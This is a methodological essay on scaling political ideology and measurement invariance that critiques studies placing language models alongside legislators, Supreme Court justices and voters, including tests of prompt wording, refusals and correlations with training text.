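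Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites on the Same Scale?*, concluded that the standard method for placing citizens and politicians on one scale, which he had helped to popularise, can go wrong. He also concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to how much the results depend on modelling assumptions and data choices. As a check, he proposed estimating the item values from legislators alone and using them to place voters, then doing the reverse. If the positions change a lot, the common scale depends on which group defined it. In a 2008 survey with eight bridging items, the positions changed little, so the method does not always fail.

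### Why the same item can work differently

Lewis and Tausanovitch suggest that the problem is that the two groups answer questions under different conditions. A survey respondent makes a snap judgement with nothing at stake, while a senator has staff, deals with lobbyists and could lose their seat. A bill can also involve something its description does not mention, such as which districts will get the money.

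Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call “Votes”*, tested how information affects the way people say they would vote on bills, in three experiments with more than 9,000 respondents. Some respondents only read about a bill. Others also learned how each party had voted, the overall result, or what the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost. This information made answers less centrist and closer to the votes of the respondent's own party in Congress. Part of the gap between moderate voters and extreme legislators may therefore come from the survey method.

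Telling people how their party voted might produce loyalty instead of better judgement, but the party information had less effect on respondents who felt confident judging the policy area, and the non-partisan information changed answers too. Hill and Huber found similar effects for opinions on Supreme Court decisions. A bridging item's cutpoint and discrimination therefore depend on what respondents know about it. In studies of language models, the link between the groups also depends on the wording of the prompt, since some models will identify a famous bill or case and have information about who supported it.

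### Whether one line can hold the answers

Scales of judges have problems even without a second group. In the item response formula, the probability of a yes vote always rises or always falls as one moves to the right. The most liberal and most conservative justices therefore should not dissent together from a decision that the justices between them support. *Ends Against the Middle* points out that they sometimes do, for example when one thinks a ruling goes too far and the other thinks it does not go far enough. A scaling method that uses only the votes has to treat the two as agreeing. The paper proposes a statistical model that allows for such votes.

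In *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points*, Lerner, McCubbins and Renberg examined the Martin–Quinn scores, the most widely used ideal points for Supreme Court justices. On an exam, stronger students should be more likely to answer every question correctly, so discrimination should have the same sign for every item. The paper found that the item values behind the Martin–Quinn scores violate this assumption. After a correction, the justices' positions changed, and so did the estimates of which justice was the median. A difference in sign can be harmless, because swapping an item's "yes" and "no" labels reverses it, but the changes in the median are still a reason not to read much into small gaps between justices.

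In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) makes a broader objection, arguing that citizens' scores mainly measure how consistently they take one side and are a poor measure of how extreme their views are. Consider a district, like one he describes, where each of five voters holds liberal views on three of five issues, and three of the five voters take the liberal side on each issue. A legislator who always follows the majority casts five liberal votes, and so looks more left-wing than every voter despite representing the district perfectly. A language model that gave the most popular answer to every question would look extreme for the same reason.

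In Broockman's surveys, which covered 12 issues with seven-point scales, about 30% of people chose one of the two most left-wing options on a typical issue, but almost nobody's average across the issues was that far left. Supporters of ideological scales reply that individual survey answers contain a lot of error, which averaging removes. Averaging reduces random error, but a middling score can still come from strong views on both sides, as Aldahoul and colleagues stress.

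### How a habit becomes an ideology

Response bias can also produce a political position. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items with a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 1. "Yes" is the conservative answer on six items and the liberal answer on the other four. A respondent says yes to everything without reading the questions, and so gives six conservative answers and four liberal ones. The best-fitting ideal point is the one at which a conservative answer has a probability of 60%:

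Φ(x) = 0.6, so x ≈ 0.25

A respondent who always says yes ends up a quarter of a unit to the right of centre without having expressed any political view, and one who always says no ends up equally far to the left. If "yes" were the conservative answer on nine of the ten items, the respondent who always says yes would be at 1.28. If it were the conservative answer on all ten, that respondent's best-fitting position would be infinitely far to the right.

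The fit of the model does little to show whether a respondent considered the questions. At a score of 0.25, the model gives conservative answers a probability of 60% and liberal ones 40%, so six conservative answers out of ten match its predictions. A person who read every question and gave six conservative answers for good reasons would also score 0.25.

Saying yes automatically to only some items also distorts the result. If a respondent's true ideal point is −0.5 and they do this for 30% of items, the estimate over many items like these comes out at about −0.26, roughly half as far left as it should be. If yes were the conservative answer to half the items and the liberal answer to the other half, the estimate would be about −0.34. Balancing the questionnaire this way stops the habit from favouring one side, but the habit still pulls the estimate towards the centre.

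### Measurement invariance

The condition that all these examples violate is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models, using a definition from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

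X stands for the answers, ξ for the underlying trait (such as ideology), y for a particular position on it, and g for the group. F gives the probabilities of the possible answers. Respondents at the same position should have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the item response model, this means every item has the same α and β in both groups. A bill is not invariant if voters and senators at the same position have different chances of supporting it.

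Researchers often test weaker conditions one at a time. For answers on a numerical scale, they commonly assume

answer = a + λξ + noise

where the *intercept* a is the average answer of someone at 0, and the *loading* λ is the amount by which the answer rises with each unit of the trait. The usual levels are:

| Level | What both groups must share | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The same items measure the same traits | Saying that the questionnaire has the same structure in both groups |
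| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how strongly the trait goes with something else, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing the groups' averages |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Comparisons that need answers to be equally precise in both groups |

As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, equal loadings mean that one unit of the trait is the same size in each group. The groups can still have different baselines. If two groups respond equally strongly to ideology but one always answers half a point higher on a five-point scale, researchers can compare differences within each group, but the groups' averages will differ even if their views are identical. A claim that a language model is to the left of the average Democrat therefore needs at least scalar invariance, which requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings.

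Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared these two families of statistical models on mood ratings from Minnesota and China. They write that a common scale requires either full invariance, where all the items work the same way in both groups, or partial invariance, where only some do. Partial invariance is a more realistic goal for comparing politicians with voters, but researchers then have to know which items work the same way.

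### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to test the items and link the two groups using only those that pass. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists three common methods. The modification index estimates how much the fit would improve if a particular item could differ between the groups. The alignment method looks for the group averages and spreads that leave most items nearly the same and a few clearly different. Direct comparison estimates the differences between items and the uncertainty in those differences.

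All three methods need a reference point, since an item can only look unusual relative to other items. If most of the bridging items share the same fault, the sound ones will look faulty. Lewis and Tausanovitch therefore warn against concluding from their results that a particular bill worked differently for senators and voters. They also warn against discarding data until the fit improves. For example, dropping the votes that only legislators cast would make the joint model fit better because legislators' positions would be less constrained, but it would not make the model's assumption any truer.

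Researchers can instead let suspect items have separate values for each group and use the rest to link the two scales. Each item with separate values weakens the link, and if every item has them, nothing links the scales. The item response model can also allow for differences within a group. Some voters may respond to bills much as legislators do, and a researcher could limit the comparison to those voters.

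Other corrections deal with how people use response scales. When people place themselves and the parties on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, one person may use 3 for a position that another calls 5. *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) builds on a 1977 method by John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey. That method estimates how each respondent shifts and stretches the scale, based on where they place parties and politicians that all respondents place.

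Suppose the Democratic Party's true position is −1 and the Republican Party's is +1, and two people both put themselves at 3. The first puts the Democrats at 2 and the Republicans at 6. Her shift is 4 and her stretch is 2, so her position is (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, between the centre and the Democrats. The second puts the Democrats at 4 and the Republicans at 7. His shift is 5.5 and his stretch is 1.5, so his position is (3 − 5.5)/1.5, or about −1.7, well to the left of the Democrats. In real surveys, Hare and colleagues found that people tend to place themselves and their own side near the middle and push opponents to the extremes, so the uncorrected answers understate how polarised Americans are.

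Jessee (2020) points out in *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* that the original correction assumes everyone perceives the parties identically and differs only in how they use the scale. If the second person does see the Democrats as a centrist party, the method wrongly treats his opinion as a habit of using the scale. A related approach asks every respondent to rate the same descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, such as the platform of a fictional party, though readers may still understand the platform differently. Binding, Koedam and Steenbergen developed an item response model for scaling political parties that distinguishes measurement problems from real differences in how an item relates to ideology. An issue that divides left from right in one country may not do so in another, and treating that difference as an error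 would remove real information.

Researchers can also compare answers issue by issue, without a scale, as Broockman recommends and as Matsusaka did with referendums. This avoids the shift and the stretch, and it would have shown that the legislator in Broockman's district agreed with the majority five times out of five. Each question must still mean the same thing to both groups. Referendums meet that requirement better than surveys because legislators and voters decide on the same text, but few laws go to a referendum, and those that do are unusually controversial.

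## Models scaled together with justices, legislators and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 language models among Supreme Court justices, members of Congress and American voters, using a separate scale for each group. They first posted the study in May 2025 with 31 models and revised it in 2026. The models' own answers could distort the scale for justices the most and the scale for voters the least.

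### Three scales built in three ways

Each model gave answers on 1,221 bills from the 118th Congress (2023–24), 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, with a different role prompt for each set. The researchers scaled each set of answers separately, so each model has three positions on three unlinked scales.

The 2025 version used NOMINATE, a method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed for congressional roll calls. It represents each legislator as a point and each vote as a pair of points, one for the bill passing and one for it failing, and assumes that legislators usually vote for the nearer outcome. For the justices, the researchers have since switched to a Bayesian item response model, which uses the formula for ideal points and adds a starting assumption about how widely positions vary.

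For voters, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of answers that varies most between respondents. In American survey data, this total mostly separates left from right, because people's answers on guns, abortion and immigration tend to go together. They calculated the weights from the survey respondents' answers, then applied them to the models' answers.

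| Scale | Items | People on the scale | Whose answers shape the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | 1,221 bills | several hundred legislators | mainly the legislators' |
| Supreme Court | 1,749 cases | 16 justices | mainly the models' |
| Voters | 46 questions | about 60,000 respondents | the respondents' alone |

When two groups are scaled together, the larger one has more influence on the cutpoints and discriminations, as Lewis and Tausanovitch found with voters and legislators. If these are estimated from voters alone, a model can be placed on the voters' scale without its answers changing those estimates. The check that Jessee proposed also requires the reverse, placing voters on a scale estimated from models. Placing models on the voters' scale still assumes that each question works the same way in models as in people.

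The revision changed the number of models and added newer ones, such as GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4, which the researchers queried in April and May. It also added tests of option order and prompt wording, a count of refusals, and a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. The conclusions became more careful. In 2025 the researchers wrote that models "have" partisan preferences, and in 2026 that they "exhibit" partisan positioning. The revision also replaced the persuasion experiment that makes up the other half of the study.

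### Moderate in Congress, liberal among voters

The models fall to the left of the moderate conservative justices. Most of them fall between the two parties in Congress. Among voters, they are close to the average strong Democrat or further left.

Part of the contrast arises because legislators are much more one-sided than voters. In the 2025 version, the typical legislator cast about 90% of votes in one political direction, while the average strong partisan in the survey gave about 80% of answers in one direction. A respondent who gave 82% liberal answers to both sets of items would look like a strong Democrat among voters and a moderate Democrat in Congress. Another part comes from the models' answers, which were more mixed on bills than on survey questions.

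A position between the parties is also hard to interpret, because any mixed voting record can produce one. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) shows how this can misplace real legislators. Some members on the far left or far right vote against their own party's bills in protest, and so vote with the opposing party. In the 116th Congress (2019–20), a standard method put Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent progressive, at about the 47th percentile of the House, counting from the left. A method that allows for a few votes out of character put her at the 3rd percentile. Models have no reason to cast protest votes, but they may cross party lines for other reasons unrelated to moderation, such as misreading a bill.

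Aldahoul and colleagues also compared models with legislators without using a scaling method. For each bill, they calculated the shares of Democrats and of Republicans who voted the same way as the model, then averaged each party's share over all bills. This avoids the problem of shifting and stretching a scale. Every model agreed more with one party than the other, but most were much closer to an even balance than members of Congress were.

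However, this check depends on which bills reach a vote. Republicans controlled the House in the 118th Congress and largely set its agenda, so a model that answered "Yay" to everything would agree with Republicans more often than with Democrats. A small tilt towards either party may come from a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the bill.

The 2025 version also mapped Congress in two dimensions. The models looked more liberal than most Democrats on the vertical axis, which the researchers interpreted as civil rights and social justice. I would treat this interpretation with caution, because a second dimension captures whatever the main left-right line leaves unexplained. If models resemble each other in ways that no legislator shares, for example in how they read a bill's summary, that similarity could also show up there.

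Work on other countries has found similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models* linked models' votes on parliamentary motions to the dimensions of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties' positions. The most capable models scored as left-leaning or centrist and showed a bias against right-wing conservative parties. Experts define the survey's dimensions, so the models cannot influence what left and right mean, but linking votes to those dimensions can still introduce error.

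### The same model on different scales

If the scales all measured the same underlying political position, a model should fall in roughly the same place on each. But GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models when scaled with members of Congress and the most liberal when scaled with voters. Its scores also vary widely by topic. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each topic so that 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. GLM 5 Turbo scored 1.92 on immigration and −1.23 on government spending. On cultural issues in the 2024 survey it scored 4.41, while nearly every other model scored between −1.8 and 0.8.

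Refusals probably explain much of this. When the researchers reworded the voter prompt, GLM 5 Turbo gave usable answers to only 19% of the questions on average, and when they dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, it gave no usable answers. A score based on a few answers depends heavily on which questions were answered and how the procedure handles missing answers. The researchers removed four other models from the topic scores for refusing too often, giving unstable answers or choosing answers based on the order of the options, but they kept GLM 5 Turbo.

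The Llama 3.1 models show a milder form of the problem. By the count of shared votes in Congress, the 8-billion-parameter model leans Democratic and the 70-billion-parameter model leans Republican. But on the 2022 survey, they have the same score on immigration (0.94) and similar scores on abortion (0.65 and 0.60).

The 2022 and 2024 surveys asked partly different questions on the same topics, which allows a further test. A model with a real leaning on a topic should show it in its answers to both surveys.

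| Model | Guns, 2022 | Guns and police, 2024 | Immigration, 2022 | Immigration, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 1.05 | 1.36 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | −0.92 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | −0.28 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Median voter | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grok 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet answer like strong Republicans on guns in both years, and GPT-4o answers like a strong Democrat throughout. But Llama 3.1 8B moves from one party's position on immigration to the other's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from the median voter's position on guns to far left of strong Democrats. The 2024 guns topic includes policing, which may account for some of the change.

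Topic scores also move in large jumps because each topic has few questions. The 2022 survey had only four on immigration, and the models' scores cluster at 0, 0.5 and 0.94. Changing one answer therefore seems to move a model about half the distance between a strong Democrat and a strong Republican. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same score.

### Whether moderation hides extremes

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models look moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out, as they do for many moderate voters. Their 2022 topic scores support this for some models. Ten of the 39 are more conservative than the average strong Republican on at least one topic, and all ten are more liberal than the average strong Democrat on another. Grok 3, for example, scores 1.05 on guns and −0.21 on healthcare.

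The description does not fit most of the other models well. GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on all eight topics, so it is consistently liberal. Claude 4.5 Haiku is the only model that is never to the left of the average strong Democrat, and it is fairly close to the median voter on most topics.

In the 2025 version, the researchers' main example of extreme views offsetting each other was Mistral Nemo, a small model that was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion and conservative on guns and police. They now leave it and three other models out of the topic scores. When they shuffled the options, the agreement among its answers to the 2022 questions had a kappa of only 0.53, so some of its apparent mix of views may have come from the order of the options.

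### Variance as a measure of inconsistency

To measure how consistent a respondent is, Aldahoul and colleagues code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculate the variance. Since every answer squared is 1, the variance is

variance = 1 − m²

where m is the respondent's average answer. If p is the share of conservative answers, then m = 2p − 1 and the variance is 4p(1 − p). It is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for one who splits evenly.

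| Respondents | Variance | Approximate split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models on survey questions, average | 0.60 | 82/18 |
| Strong partisans among voters, average | 0.61 | 81/19 |
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73/27 |
| Models on court cases | 0.99 | 55/45 |
| Legislators, median (2025 version) | 0.37 | 90/10 |
| Justices, median (2025 version) | 0.25 | 93/7 |

A typical model is about as one-sided as a strong partisan on survey questions, but close to evenly split on court cases.

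Under this formula, the variance depends only on the share of conservative answers, so it adds no information to that share. A respondent with a moderate overall score always counts as inconsistent, and one with an extreme score as consistent. A voter who holds a carefully reasoned position between the parties gets the same variance as one who answers by tossing a coin. The variance therefore can't show that a model's moderate average hides contradictions, though the topic scores can, within their limits.

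The label "inconsistent" is especially doubtful for court cases. A judge who applied the law faithfully would rule for liberal outcomes in some cases and conservative outcomes in others, and so could have a variance near 1 while being coherent in legal terms. A model that remembered and repeated the Court's rulings would also have a variance near 1, as long as those rulings divided fairly evenly between liberal and conservative outcomes.

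The justices' median variance of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with the Court's many unanimous decisions, unless it comes from a narrower set of cases or a different way of coding votes. If, for example, a fifth of the Court's rulings were unanimously liberal and another fifth unanimously conservative, every justice would have voted each way at least 20% of the time, and no justice could have a variance below 0.64. Until it is clear how the 0.25 was calculated, the gap between it and the models' 0.99 is not a reliable measure of how much less consistent the models are.

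Aldahoul and colleagues also use a measure based on the item response model, 1/SE, where SE is the standard error of a respondent's ideal point. They treat a precisely estimated position as a sign of consistency. But precision mostly reflects how much the items reveal about someone at that position. With φ for the height of the normal curve and z = βx − α, one item contributes information of

β²φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

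and 1/SE is the square root of the total over all items. Take a made-up survey of 46 items, all with a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and two respondents who both answer just as the model predicts:

| Respondent's position | Expected split | Variance | 1/SE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 98/2 | 0.09 | 4.9 |

The respondent at 1 is far more consistent when measured by variance, but the respondent at 0 is more than twice as consistent when measured by 1/SE, only because the questions discriminate best around 0. Both respondents follow the statistical model exactly. In a real survey the cutpoints are spread out, which weakens the effect but does not eliminate it.

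In the 2025 version, the researchers presented an earlier form of this measure, based on the standard deviation of the estimated position, as showing the same result as the variance. The results disagree, since only two models were less consistent than the median voter by variance, while most were by the item response measure.

### Repeating, reordering and rewording the questions

The researchers checked stability and option order for the 31 models of the first version. They report Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of answers. The table gives the median across these models.

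| Items | Same order of options | Shuffled options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey questions, 2022 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Survey questions, 2024 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Court cases | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Bills | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Almost all of the models give nearly the same answers when asked the same questions again. Shuffling the answer options has a larger effect, especially on bills. A few results are far below the medians. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had a kappa of −0.01 on the 2022 questions and −0.10 on the bills, so its answers before and after shuffling agreed no more often than they would by chance. DeepSeek 2 Lite scored 0.98 on bills when the options stayed in the same order and 0.23 when they were shuffled.

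For the revision, the researchers tested whether rewording the voter prompt changed the newer set of models' answers to the 2022 survey questions. They wrote three other versions of the prompt, including one without the instruction to pretend and one that asked the model to answer as a large language model. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the answers to each version agreed with the answers to the original prompt.

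| Change to the prompt | Kappa, models that answered at least half the questions under every prompt | Kappa, all models, with refusals counted as an answer | Questions with usable answers, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter prompt reworded | 0.77 | 0.67 | 87% |
| No instruction to pretend | 0.72 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Asked to answer as an LLM | 0.62 | 0.53 | 74% |

For a model that gives 82% liberal answers under both prompts, chance alone would produce about 70% agreement. A kappa of 0.77 means about three of the 46 answers change between prompts, and 0.62 means about five do. If all five changed in the same direction, the model's share of conservative answers would rise from 18% to 29% or fall to 7%. Most models would still lean left after such a change, but the ranking of models with similar scores would not hold.

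Some older models were more consistent than the newest ones. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.96 when the voter prompt was reworded and 0.82 when it answered as an LLM. The corresponding kappas for GPT-5.4 were 0.80 and 0.55, even though it still answered nearly every question. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer OpenAI models are more consistent when the questions themselves are reworded. GPT-5.4 may respond more to the role it is given, in which case the study's results would depend more on the instruction to "pretend you are a U.S. voter".

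Several of Google's newer models answered too rarely to be placed on the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave no usable answers under the reworded voter prompts. Without the instruction to pretend, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a usable answer to only one question, and because that answer matched its original one, its kappa was a perfect 1. The averages therefore describe only models that take sides, and the missing models are mostly recent Google ones.

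These rewordings covered only the survey. There was no comparable test of wording for the prompts on bills and court cases, where the models' answers were more mixed.

### Base models and their assistants

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the 2022 questions to find out where the consistency comes from. They took each model's most common answer over ten runs.

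| Model | Base: conservative answers | Base: variance | Instruction-tuned: conservative answers | Instruction-tuned: variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 3 | 41% | 0.97 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 0.77 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 1.00 | 20% | 0.63 |

The percentages here are shares of the questions each model answered. The researchers report 37% for Falcon's base model because they divide by all 46 questions, but the model answered only 41. The variance of 0.97 matches the higher percentage that results from dividing by 41.

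All three models moved left with instruction tuning and became about as one-sided as strong partisans. This does not by itself show that the companies' training gives models their politics, because a base model near an even split may have no view to change, as the results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest. Instruction tuning may both teach a model to respond to the question and shift how it responds.

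Llama 3.1 70B is the most informative case. Its base model gave only 26% conservative answers, so at least some of the model's lean was there before tuning. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and it covers only three pairs of models, none of them recent, so it can't show how much each stage of training contributes.

### Sixteen justices and forty models

The table of court cases has 56 rows, 40 for models and 16 for justices. The models' share of the data is larger than their share of the rows, because at most nine justices vote in a case and 305 of the 1,749 cases have no recorded votes by justices. The other 1,444 cases have at most about 13,000 votes, while the models supply up to 70,000 answers, or about 84% of the total.

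The values for each case therefore depend mainly on how the models divided over it. In the 305 cases without votes, they depend only on the models' answers, and those cases can still change the models' positions. A case that sharply separates Justice Thomas from Justice Sotomayor may not separate one chatbot from another, and its estimated discrimination will then be low. The joint scale may largely describe differences among models, with the justices placed on it afterwards. A reader told that a model is to the left of a particular justice wants the reverse, a scale that describes differences among justices, with the models placed on it.

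Unanimous decisions, which contain no information about how the justices differ, make the problem worse. When nine justices agree and half of the models take the other side, those models disagree with liberals and conservatives alike. A left-right scale cannot represent that disagreement, so the estimation must either treat it as noise or distort the scale to fit it.

In practice, the justices and the models also answer different questions. A justice reads full briefs, hears argument and discusses the case with colleagues, while a model reads a summary. The results of Zheng and colleagues also suggest that models recall many of the Court's rulings. A model that partly remembers the rulings and partly guesses would end up near the middle of the Court. Most of the models are roughly there, so their position is weak evidence that they hold moderate legal views.

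A joint scale can give a clear position to a model whose answers have little to do with the questions, just as it can to a respondent who always says yes. For example, it places Llama 3.2 1B at the liberal extreme of the models, although by the count of shared votes in Congress the model is among the most Republican-leaning. Its answers on bills changed with the order of the options, as they would if it picked by position. If it mostly picked the first option, "Yay", the Republican agenda of the House could explain its apparent Republican lean.

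Aldahoul and colleagues answer some of these objections in the 2026 version. They limit their claims to the role in the prompt, and consider their main conclusions broadly robust to changes in prompt design. They also regard the dependence on context as a finding in itself, because it means developers can use training data, training goals and default instructions to change the positions their models express.

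This is a good reply to the objection that a model has no single ideology, since the study doesn't claim one. It does not address the court table, where a given distance between a model and a justice may not mean anything even within one role. As the voters' scale suggests, the researchers could estimate each case's values from the justices alone, using only the divided decisions, and then place the models on the resulting scale. With at most nine votes per case, the values would be imprecise and the margins of error around each model wide. But if the models still came out to the left of the moderate conservatives, that placement would no longer depend on using the models' own answers to define the scale.

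## Comparing models with the public on 32 Supreme Court cases

Researchers can also compare models with people without building a scale. Xu and colleagues asked eight models about the 32 cases in the survey by Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, and measured how often each model supported the Court's decision in each case. They correlated these rates with support among the public, Democrats, Republicans and the justices. They also estimated how much the text models are trained on supported each decision, and concluded that models reflect this text and don't strongly match the public.

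### Where the support rates come from

The six templates used three answer formats, each with the options in both orders. Depending on the format, the model replied A or B, repeated one of the options word for word, or said whether it preferred the first opinion to the second. Using both orders cancels out a tendency to pick the first option or say yes, but it also pulls the support rates of a model with that tendency towards 0.5.

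The public's rate is the share of respondents who agreed with the decision, and the Court's is the share of justices in the majority, which is always more than half. A model could therefore agree with every ruling and still not correlate with the Court. A high correlation would mean that the model supported rulings more often when the justices were less divided.

### Estimating the lean of training text

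Xu and colleagues searched five large public collections of text. Allen AI's two OLMo models were trained on one of them, Dolma. For the other models, the collections are only stand-ins for the training data, because the developers filtered the text, added to it or kept their training data private. The stand-in for Meta's Llama 3 models is RedPajama.

For each case, the researchers searched for documents that contained its keywords, usually two phrases about the subject and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, on execution by lethal injection, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept documents of up to about 4,000 words, which left 57 to 2,005 documents per case from Dolma. Llama 3 70B then rated whether each document supported or opposed an opinion about the case, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as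 unrelated. The researchers averaged the ratings and rescaled the average to between 0 and 1.

A research assistant checked Llama's ratings by rating a sample of the documents by hand, and the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.68. Two people who rated the same 20 documents reached 0.76, so the model did nearly as well as a second person. The researchers also recalculated each average 100 times from a random 80% of the documents, and the averages barely changed. This shows that they had enough documents, but it can't reveal a fault in the keywords or the ratings, because every subset would share it.

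Some average ratings look wrong. In the two cases about Donald Trump's tax records, Dolma's documents scored about 1.5 out of 5, which means strong opposition to decisions that 61% of the public supported. The study's example rating prompt, for a case on handguns, asks whether a document supports letting governments ban them, which is the opposite of what the Court held. If the researchers did not reverse the ratings in every such case, some averages measure opposition to the Court's decision instead of support. Such errors would usually weaken a correlation with the models' answers, so they probably did not create the result.

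Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models in the comparison. If its own opinions influenced its ratings, the text would appear closer to Llama's opinions than it is.

### The main correlations

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-instruct | Dolma | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
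| OLMo-SFT | Dolma | 0.57 | 0.28 to 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | RedPajama | 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | Democrats | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.71 |

The intervals, which the study does not report, come from the Fisher transformation, a standard method that converts a correlation *r* to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For *n* cases, z has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Llama 3 70B's correlation of 0.48 with Democrats' opinions gives a z of 0.523, with a standard error of 0.186 for 32 cases. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.159 to 0.887, which converts back to correlations of 0.16 and 0.71. The true correlation could therefore be weak or strong.

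Six of the eight models correlated significantly with the Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR collections. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not disclosed. The three collections lean in similar directions, so the results suggest that models resemble this kind of text in general, but don't show that each model reflects its own training text.

Most models had no significant correlation with the public, but this is weak evidence that they differ from the public. With 32 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance more often than not.

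### Testing the difference between two correlations

Llama 3 70B's answers had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats. To say that the model is closer to the text, a researcher has to test the difference between the two numbers. They are not independent, because both use the same 32 support rates from the model. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which allows for this. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, give it as

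t = (r₁ − r₂) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the model's correlations with the two rivals, and r₁₂ is the rivals' correlation with each other. With 32 cases, the difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 2.05. The more alike the rivals are, the smaller the difference that the test can detect:

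| Correlation between RedPajama and Democrats (assumed) | t for 0.53 against 0.48 | Democrats' correlation with the model would have to be below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

A gap of 0.05 is far too small to be significant, whatever the correlation between the rivals. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference. Their printed formula has a different correlation in place of r₁₂ in the numerator, probably by mistake, but this would not change the result for Llama.

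T0, a 2021 model, could be mistaken for the one model that resembles people, because its only significant correlation was with the public. The Williams test showed that T0 was closer to the public than to the Court, but found no significant difference between its correlation with the public and its correlations with Democrats or any of the text collections. Graham and Baldwin warn that a significant correlation and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The study also allows 72 comparisons, of eight models with four human groups and five collections. About four of these would look significant by chance even if no model resembled any group or collection.

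The Williams test and the Fisher transformation both assume normally distributed data (*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, 2021). Support rates lie between 0 and 1, so the intervals and tests here are approximate.

### A perfect correlation 40 points apart

Suppose a model supports the Court's decisions in three cases at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the public supports them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation is 1, even though the model's support is 40 points higher in every case. This is Achen's objection again, and it applies to every correlation in the study.

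The correlation also depends on which side's support researchers count in each case. Suppose a model supports the Court at 0.7 in one case and 0.6 in another, and the public at 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation is −1. If the researchers instead count support for the losing side in the second case, the model's rates become 0.7 and 0.4 and the public's become 0.6 and 0.3. The correlation is now +1, although nobody's views have changed and the gap in each case is still 10 points. The effect is smaller with 32 cases, but some of the Court's decisions in the survey were liberal and others conservative, so counting support for the conservative side rather than for the Court could give noticeably different correlations.

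### Measuring the distance between answers

Other studies measure the distance between a model's answers and people's. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other, counting both the share of answers that must move and how far they move along the answer scale. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* ignores the order of the options. It reflects how much one can learn from a single answer about whether it came from the model or the public, and reaches 1 when the two never give the same answer.

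| Public | Model | Wasserstein distance (0 to 1) | Jensen–Shannon distance (0 to 1) |
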